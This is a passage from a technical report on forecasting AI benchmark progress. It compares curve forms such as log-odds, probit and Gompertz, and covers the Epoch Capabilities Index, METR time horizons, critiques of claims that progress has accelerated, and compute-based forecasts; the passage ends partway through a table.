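When question difficulties are normally distributed, the probit of the average score still rises in a straight line with the model's level if the chance of success on each question changes gradually rather than jumping at a threshold. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) models the chance of success on a question as Φ(η − γZ), where η is the model's level, Z is the question's difficulty, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and γ is how strongly difficulty matters. The average score is Φ(η/√(1 + γ²)), so its probit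 is proportional to η, and a larger γ makes the line flatter.

This blurring gives real scores gentler steps than the toy example, because a model that is improving inside a gap also becomes more likely to answer the questions just below and just above it correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a gap can leave the score unchanged, but that is a worst case. In their sigmoid model, any rise in general ability raises the chance of success on every question.

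Their data suggest that neither an even spread nor a bell shape describes the question difficulties in every benchmark. They measured how far, on average, a benchmark's questions would have to move along the 0-to-1 range to be evenly spread. This distance ranged from 0.036 on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 agent tasks, to 0.178 on ScienceQA, a large set of science questions, and was at least 0.10 in ten of the 25 benchmarks. It would be about 0.15 for 500 questions in an exact logistic distribution, and about 0.13 for 200. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is at 0.164, while GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is at 0.080, roughly midway between even and logistic. The measure cannot distinguish difficulties bunched in the middle from those bunched at one end, so a value near 0.15 does not prove that log-odds are the right scale.

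### Other curves

Forecasters have several alternatives to an unbounded line in raw accuracy and a line in log-odds. In each formula below, x = a + bt, where t is time and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to past scores.

| Form | Score p | Quantity that rises in a straight line | Implied difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | x, held between 0 and 1 | p, until it reaches a limit | Even, with sharp ends |
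| Log-odds | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | ln(p/(1−p)) | Logistic |
| Probit | Φ(x) | Φ⁻¹(p) | Normal, with fewer extreme questions than logistic |
| Gompertz curve | exp(−e^(−x)) | −ln(−ln p) | Lopsided, with a long tail of hard questions |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 1 − e^(−x), for x above 0 | −ln(1−p) | Exponential: densest at the easy end, then thinning out |

The Gompertz curve is an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at a score of 37%, not 50%, and approaches the ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate gives a curve with no slow start, because it implies that models remove the same fraction of the remaining errors each year.

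Log-odds combine two simpler scales, since ln(p/(1−p)) = ln p − ln(1−p), where p is the score. When p is near 0, the second term is close to 0, so log-odds behave like the logarithm of the score. At a score of 5%, the log-odds are −2.94 and the logarithm of the score is −3.00. When p is near 1, the first term is close to 0, so log-odds behave like minus the logarithm of the error rate. At a score of 95%, the log-odds are 2.94 and minus the logarithm of the error rate is 3.00. A straight line in log-odds therefore means that the score grows exponentially when it is near 0 and the error rate shrinks exponentially when the score is near 1, both at the same rate. These rates need not match on a real benchmark, because the first depends on its easiest questions and the second on its hardest.

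The earlier example, in which the frontier score rises from 40% to 60% in a year, shows how far these forms can diverge even when all five curves pass exactly through both scores.

| Form | Score midway through that year | One year after 60% | Two years after 60% | Years from 60% to 95% | Years from 60% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 50.0% | 80% | 100% | 1.8 | 1.95 |
| Probit | 50.0% | 78% | 90% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
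| Log-odds | 50.0% | 77% | 88% | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Gompertz curve | 50.5% | 75% | 85% | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 51.0% | 73% | 82% | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Midway through the year, the curves differ by one percentage point, which is too small to detect in any real series of scores. A year after the last score, they differ by seven points, and they reach 99% up to seven years apart.

Forecasts in log-odds and in the logarithm of the error rate differ in how fast errors disappear. In the year of data, the error rate fell from 60% to 40%, a factor of 1.5. Extending the logarithm of the error rate keeps that factor constant. Extending log-odds raises it to 1.75 in the next year and 1.96 in the year after, and it eventually approaches 2.25. In a log-odds forecast from the middle of the range, errors therefore fall at a faster proportional rate than they have so far.

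### How well the forms fit existing scores

Ho and colleagues compared a sigmoid with a clipped line on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated one capability number for each model and used it, instead of time, as the horizontal axis. They started by assuming that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to capability unless a benchmark is much too easy or too hard. They chose a sigmoid for their main analysis because they expected smooth transitions at either end.

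In an appendix, they replaced the sigmoid with the clipped line and compared the two by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding some of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The share of variation explained (R²) was 0.864 for the sigmoid and 0.868 for the clipped line. The typical error (RMSE) was 9.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 9.7 for the clipped line.

In the same comparison, the sigmoid had a lower Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that includes a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better, and a difference of 18 would normally be strong evidence for the sigmoid. But this assumes that the 1,324 errors are independent, and errors on the same benchmark or from the same model probably are not, so the result is a tie in practice.

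*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to frontier scores over time, which is closer to a forecaster's task. For each of five benchmarks, it compared a straight line with two four-parameter curves, a logistic and a Gompertz. The table gives the AIC of each fit.

| Benchmark | Frontier scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
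| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic curve has the lowest AIC on two benchmarks, the straight line on two and the Gompertz curve on one. AIC differences of less than about 2 are usually too small to matter. The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3, and on MMLU and GSM8K all three forms are within about 2 of each other.

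The two clear results are weaker than they look. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve leads the straight line by 12.9, but it fits four parameters to only eight points. The standard small-sample correction would reduce the lead to about 2, or reverse it if the size of the errors counts as another parameter. On MATH, the straight line leads by 7.5. A four-parameter logistic curve with free limits can approximate a straight line arbitrarily closely, so it should trail by at most 4, the penalty for its two extra parameters. The rest of the gap probably reflects restrictions on the fitted limits or a search that missed the best fit.

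Krakauer estimated the ceilings from the data. The estimate for MMLU was 94%, almost the same as the 93.5% implied by the audit of its questions. The estimate for HumanEval was 104%, which is impossible, and the estimate for GPQA Diamond was 92%, below the 95.45% scored by the best model on Vals AI's leaderboard.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, ran a larger comparison of scales for a different purpose: predicting a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. They used 2,604 published scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores, transformed the rest, predicted the hidden ones and converted the predictions back to percentages. The table shows the median error of their final prediction method, as a percentage of the true score.

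| Scale | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 7.77% |
| Probit | 7.80% |
| Rank within the benchmark | 8.00% |
| Raw accuracy | 8.25% |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 8.84% |
| Square root | 8.95% |
| Logarithm of the score | 9.68% |

Log-odds and probit are practically tied, and the error with raw accuracy is about half a percentage point higher. The ranking depends partly on the prediction method. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a score from the most similar models, raw accuracy had a slightly lower error (9.33%) than log-odds (9.40%). The logarithm of the score did worse than raw accuracy with both methods, even though relative error gives extra weight to low scores, where a logarithm should help most. On an August 2026 update with 4,905 scores, log-odds and probit tied again, with an error of 7.7%.

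These results are good evidence that scores on different benchmarks line up better in log-odds than in percentages. They are weaker evidence about forecasting, because most of the hidden scores lie within the range that other models have reached. Ranks, for example, work well for filling in missing scores but are useless for forecasting a record, because no past score shows what percentage a new top rank corresponds to.

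Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used log-odds to model record-breaking results on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. They deliberately tried no other transformation, to avoid picking one that happened to suit their data. Successive improvements shrank even in log-odds. In their fitted trend, the tenth improvement on a typical benchmark is about a quarter the size of the first. A forecaster should therefore not expect equal steps in log-odds from one record to the next, although progress over time may not have slowed, because records may also have come more often.

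### Forms that tie on past scores can still diverge

The tie between the sigmoid and the clipped line is less surprising given how close the two curves are in the middle of the range. If they cross at 50% with the same slope, they differ by less than 2 percentage points between 25% and 75%, but where the line reaches 100%, the sigmoid is only at 88%. Typical forecast errors of nearly 10 points, like those of Ho and colleagues, would hide the difference over most of the range. The difference still matters for a forecast of when models will reach 95%.

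The same thing happens in related problems. *Two Calls, Two Moments* examines how accuracy improves when an AI model answers a question many times and the majority answer counts. It fits two models of question difficulty to the same data. In its examples, the two fits give similar forecasts for a limited number of votes but different forecasts for unlimited votes. Accuracy with unlimited votes depends on how many questions the AI model gets right about half the time, which the two fits estimate differently.

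Even accurate forecasts may not show which of two functional forms is better if they don't extrapolate far enough. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) predicts AI agents' scores after 12 hours of work from their scores at 2 and 4 hours. The median relative error was 10.7% for a curve based on repeated attempts and 10.9% for a sigmoid in the logarithm of time. Both curves level off at a limit set for each task, so they could hardly differ much once an agent was close to that limit.

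A better fit to past scores is therefore a weak reason to prefer one scale, especially when forecasting dates when scores will be near the ceiling. Testing forecasts against later scores is more informative, and so are results for individual questions. In year 6 of the toy example, the bunched benchmark and the version with three very hard questions both have a score of 70%, and a forecaster could not distinguish them by fitting a curve to the scores. With a gradual threshold, the forecaster could distinguish them through repeated attempts, because the best model would sometimes solve the question at difficulty 6.6, just above its ability of 6, but almost never one at 14. If the best models never solve the remaining questions in many attempts, a forecaster should expect slower progress than the log-odds line implies.

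## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

Scores near either limit carry little information about ability, so a forecast from a single benchmark can use only the short period in which the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For example, if a benchmark has 200 independent questions and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1 for each unit of ability, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 0.14 units at a score of 50% and 0.51 units at 98%.

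A benchmark with a wider spread of difficulties is useful over a wider range of ability but is less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty are very sensitive to ability in a narrow range, while 1,000 questions of very different difficulty include only a few at each level. Forecasters who want a long trend therefore combine many benchmarks.

### One number for each model and a curve for each benchmark

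Ho and colleagues link a model's score on a benchmark to its general capability with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the sigmoid, C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α is how sharply the score rises around that point. The log-odds of the score are α(C − D), so for every benchmark they form a straight line when plotted against capability. The curve that converts capability into a score is called the link function, and here only its position and steepness vary between benchmarks.

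The method is similar to item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Land and Bikel's curve for individual questions comes from the same theory. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item because question-level results are often unavailable. A drawback is that splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight.

Two benchmarks can be placed on one scale if at least one model has been scored on both. In this example, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

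| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Q | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| R | not tested | 60% | 3.99 |

Q's 90% on the easy benchmark is 2.20 in log-odds, so its capability is 2.20. Its 20% on the hard benchmark is −1.39, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.39 above Q's capability, at 3.58. R scored 60% on the hard benchmark, which is 0.41 in log-odds, so its capability is 0.41 above that difficulty, at 3.99. The formula now predicts the missing scores. R would score 98% on the easy benchmark, and P would score 3% on the hard one.

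One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope as well. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, the same scores would put R at 3.09. A second shared model could help distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 2. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its expected score on the hard one would be about 35% with a slope of 1 and about 53% with a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues exclude models with three or fewer benchmark scores to ensure enough overlap.

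They estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Scores near 0% or 100% have little effect on the estimates because the curve is flat there. The current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also uses Bayesian statistics to express uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

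The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between 15 benchmarks, so models that do well on one usually do well on others. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category, so these results provide no evidence that each category needs its own scale.

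But some developers' models have particular strengths. Ho and colleagues' formula predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. The record on a coding benchmark will often belong to a model that is unusually good at coding for its general capability, so a forecast of the record from general capability alone will often be too low.

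### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change C − D, so it doesn't change any predicted score. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Benchmark scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. In the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

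GPT-5 scores 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage is meaningful. But if one gap between models is twice another on the first scale, it is also twice as large on the second, as with temperature differences in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Turning a capability forecast back into a score

To forecast a benchmark score, the forecaster extends the trend in C, puts the result into the benchmark's curve and restores the floor and ceiling:

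score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(α(C − D))

For example, the trend Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 puts the best model's ECI at about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The table converts this forecast into scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 165, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

| ECI | Score, slope of 0.15 per point | Score, slope of 0.30 per point |
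|---|---|---|
| 166.2 | 55% | 59% |
| 170.0 | 68% | 82% |
| 176.4 | 85% | 97% |

The same level of capability can produce very different scores on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning effort scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath.

If C rises by the same amount each year, every benchmark's log-odds also rise in a straight line. A forecast based on the ECI therefore still extrapolates log-odds, but it estimates the pace of progress from many benchmarks. Forecasters can also make it before scores on the target benchmark begin to rise.

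The method's main weakness is the curve it fits to the target benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which most models still score near the floor. If so, models would reach a given score earlier than forecast. For a benchmark that depends heavily on specialised skills, they suggest that extrapolating its own scores may work better.

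### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time a person takes to complete a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The paper put o3's time horizon at around 110 minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times people and tests AI models on its set of 228 tasks. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and records each run as a success or failure.

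METR fits these results with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of success as a straight line:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for the task, and a and b are constants estimated for each model. The 50% horizon h is the time at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂(h) = a/b. The formula can then be written as:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂(h) − log₂(t))

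This has the same form as Ho and colleagues' formula, with log₂(h) as capability, log₂(t) as difficulty and b as the slope. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, which gives its scale a natural unit. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from AI models' results and then relates it to human time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and b is 0.6. Its chance of success is 77% on a 15-minute task and 23% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

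If log₂(h) rises by 3 a year, the horizon doubles three times a year:

| Year | 50% horizon | log₂ of hours | Success on a four-hour task | Log-odds of that success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 23% | −1.2 |
| 1 | 8 hours | 3 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 6 | 92% | 2.4 |

The same progress is exponential in hours, a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in percentages.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score, C, predicts its horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). In their formula, the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58). Because the horizon grows exponentially with C, an error of only 0.1 in C changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

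A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, who would usually need longer than an experienced colleague.

### Has progress accelerated?

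Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. When they repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year.

They also looked for a change in the growth rate. In the best fit, growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just below the twofold threshold they had set for detecting one.

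To test the method, they simulated data in which capability rose at a constant pace. The method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, someone who thought an acceleration was 50% likely should be only 72% confident after a detection, even if the method never missed a real one.

Later analyses found more evidence of a change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024. Epoch AI considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

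The September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to other models. The best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no later model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the data ends. The trend had reached 164.5 by then, but the record was still inside the 90% prediction interval.

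### Lewis's case against comparing speeds

In an August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis argues that these scales can't show how fast AI capability is growing, because equal steps on them need not be equal gains in capability.

The first premise is that the link function determines the size of the gaps between models. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% put three models at about −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. A different S-shaped curve could fit the data equally well and give different gaps. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself, because even replacing every ECI value with its rank would give a similar-looking chart.

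The ECI's second premise is that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. If scores rise faster on new benchmarks than they did on old ones, the models may be improving faster, or the new benchmarks may cover a narrower range of ability. The fit can distinguish these explanations only by assuming a shared shape. Without that assumption, the data give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

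The third premise is that people design and choose benchmarks to separate current models. Many benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. If the ECI now gives more weight to reasoning, newer models could appear to improve faster in general when they have mainly improved at reasoning.

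The fourth premise is that METR's time horizon is nearly a benchmark score on another scale. A model with twice the horizon completes about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks. This pattern would arise if task lengths were spread evenly over the roughly 17 doublings from one second to 30 hours.

The shortest quarter of tasks in METR's suite are mostly single actions, while most of the rest require many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. Longer tasks may therefore separate models more sharply, so steady progress could look faster once models reach them. METR's trend does steepen around the point where models reach these longer tasks.

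Lewis concludes that the ECI and METR's time horizons may agree on an acceleration in 2024 because both began testing reasoning more heavily as reasoning models arrived. The two measures also share some data, since Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists those horizons among the ECI's 59 inputs.

Lewis also argues against treating hours as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis suggests that human completion time grows exponentially with difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

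### Replies and Epoch AI's position

A commenter asked how Lewis could call the choice of link function minor when the rest of the argument depends on it. Lewis replied that changing the function for all benchmarks at once would probably preserve the broad trend. The larger problem is assuming that the function has the same shape for tests of chess, science and coding.

The commenter also proposed three tests of the argument: refit the ECI with other link functions, score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it, or allow different slopes for benchmarks released before and after a model. Lewis expected the acceleration to survive a change of link function and to weaken only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not treat that as confirmation, but would count a failed test as strong evidence against the acceleration. Ho and colleagues' comparison with a clipped line tested how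 well each curve predicts scores, not whether the 2024 break remains, so it doesn't settle the question.

Epoch AI agrees that absolute ECI values are meaningless, but says the differences between them are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. It also says that other quantities people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

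Lewis's objection to this is strong because nobody has an independent measure of "impressiveness" that could show whether the two 10-point rises are equal. The proposed explanation for the 2024 acceleration is less certain, and Lewis calls the evidence for it far from conclusive. Models may really have improved faster while benchmark designers changed what they tested.

### Which forecasts the argument affects

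Suppose one researcher estimates the best model's capability, C, as 0, 1 and 2 in three successive years. A second researcher reports e^C instead, which gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second. If converted correctly, both scales give the same past benchmark scores, so we cannot use those scores to tell which researcher is right about acceleration.

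Two forecasters who extend the same curve make the same forecast, even if one plots capability and the other plots its exponential. If the first extends a straight line to 3, the second extends an exponential curve to e³, or about 20.1, which is the same capability. Both predict a score of 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 on the first scale.

But if the second researcher draws a straight line through the last two values, the next one is 12.1, which is equivalent to a capability of 2.49 and gives a predicted score of 38%. The choice of scale affects a score forecast only through the trend that the forecaster extends. Next year's result can show which trend worked better, but there is no comparable test for a claim that capability growth doubled in speed.

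Lewis's argument is therefore mainly a problem for claims about speed. It also gives forecasters a reason to be careful with benchmarks unlike those in the ECI. If recent ECI growth mostly reflects better reasoning, it may predict scores on new reasoning tests well but overestimate progress on other kinds of test.

### Does ten times longer always mean equally harder?

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line this implies with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models, that can be steep in some places and flat in others. One version also estimates each task's difficulty separately and allows for similarities between related tasks.

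They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check their models, they predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Both versions did better than a slightly improved form of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

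Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore measure ability on its tasks better than it measures the length of task a model can complete.

This result makes the flat stretch an unlikely cause of the 2024 acceleration in METR's chart, because the ability estimates follow nearly the same path without the conversion to time. It doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, while Lewis suspects that longer tasks separate them more sharply.

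Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current set.

### Horizons on work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons estimated from ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

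Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading an ECI-based horizon as the length of real work a model can complete reliably. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because if internal horizons were always 33 times shorter, they would still double at the same rate. Naam does report that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, but four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

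Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, could explain some of the gap. In the earlier example, the 50% horizon was one hour and the 80% horizon was 12 minutes. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the model would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then fall to about 2.4 minutes, even though its ability on the other tasks had not changed.

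## Putting time or training compute on the horizontal axis

So far, the trends in capability scores and time horizons have all run against the date. A forecaster can instead plot progress against training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute replaces the date but not the score, so the forecaster still has to choose a vertical scale. The usual choice is log-odds:

log-odds of the score = a + b × ln(compute)

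In percentages, this is a sigmoid function of ln(compute). Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted this form to benchmark scores, along with a version that uses release date instead of ln(compute).

### From compute to a date

A compute-based forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate each model's training compute. For a standard language model, this is about 6 × parameters × tokens of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word.
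2. Adjust for models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size.
3. Fit the normalised score against the logarithm of compute.
4. Forecast how fast compute will grow, and convert the result into a date.

For the third step, Pimpale and colleagues use only frontier models, and which models count as frontier depends on the axis. On the compute axis, a model counts if no model trained with less compute scored higher. A small, efficient model can therefore count even if it never had the highest score overall.

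Suppose the frontier score rises from 40% to 60% while compute grows 4.5-fold. The slope b is then 0.54, and each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by about 1.45. Reaching 95% takes about 111 times as much compute as the 60% model used. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the score reaches 95% in 3.1 years, the same as on the time axis. If compute grows threefold a year, it takes 4.3 years.

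The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but these figures cover each company's total compute spending, not the cost of its largest training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year.

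Epoch AI's 2023 study of benchmark predictability shows how much the timing of a forecast depends on the assumed growth rate of compute. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The fitted curve reached 80% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with about a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That roughly eightfold increase would take 1.4 years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and three years if it only doubles each year.

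### Scaled compute

Developers often train a small model on far more data than is optimal for its training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model performs worse than its training compute would suggest. Epoch AI and Pimpale et al. correct for this with scaled compute, the smallest training compute that would have achieved the same loss.

A model's scaled compute is the least training compute that would give the same loss, with loss estimated from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the combination that reaches the same loss with the least compute is about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, which would take about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model's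 scaled compute is therefore about half the compute used to train it.

This correction applies one scaling law to every model, so it does not adjust for better data or a better architecture. Models with those improvements score higher at the same scaled compute.

### What the date includes

Pimpale and colleagues see no inherent reason why a release date should affect performance, but they use it because it reflects both growing compute and improving algorithms. It also depends on when developers choose to release their models. If a developer holds back a finished model for six months, the record score stays flat and then jumps, even though research continued at its usual pace.

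A forecaster who extends a trend in time assumes that all these influences together will keep producing the same rate of progress, which they don't always do. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more effort on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

Plotting scores against compute isolates one of these influences, but the curve shifts to the left as algorithms improve, because models reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that better data also contributes to this shift, which makes the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

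### How fast the curve moves

Ho and colleagues measured the shift by writing a model's capability score C as:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and b is the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The models in a family share a training recipe, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. The paper then calculates b for models at the capability frontier, where it rose by 0.297 a year.

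The frontier gained 0.55 capability units a year. Subtracting the contribution of algorithms leaves about 0.253 units for compute. Each unit increase in the natural log of compute adds 0.168 capability units, so this gain corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year (e^(0.253/0.168) ≈ 4.5). If algorithms had stopped improving, the same growth in compute would have produced only 46% of the observed progress.

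If progress in the 40-to-60 example slowed to 46% of its former pace, the log-odds trend would reach 69% after another year instead of 77%, and it would take 6.8 years instead of 3.1 to reach 95%.

The split between compute and algorithms depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| LLaMA family | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Remaining yearly gain | Share of progress left without better algorithms | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
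|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 45% | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 53% | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 27% | 20× (7× to 50×) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 46% | 6× |

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from 1× (no improvement) to 50×. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

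The implied 4.5-fold growth agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, but this is weak evidence that k is right. Because b is the part of the gain that compute doesn't explain, changing k mostly changes how the gain is divided between compute and b. The three families imply compute growth of 3.5- to 4.3-fold a year, even though their estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of five.

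The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much higher figure. A commenter objected that the result was driven by models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models can easily beat these on efficiency. The rate at the capability frontier is the relevant one for forecasting the best score.

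### A compute curve can hide algorithmic progress

Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a forecaster who fits one curve against compute to models released over several years attributes the whole gain to compute. With Ho and colleagues' figures, the curve's slope would be 0.55/1.51, or about 0.37 capability units per e-fold of compute, more than twice the 0.168 found within families.

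This causes no error while compute keeps growing at the same rate. The table shows the yearly capability gain each method would forecast if that rate changed. The last column adds 0.297 units a year from algorithms to the gain from compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Trend in time | Compute curve from one family | Compute curve across years | Compute and algorithms separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
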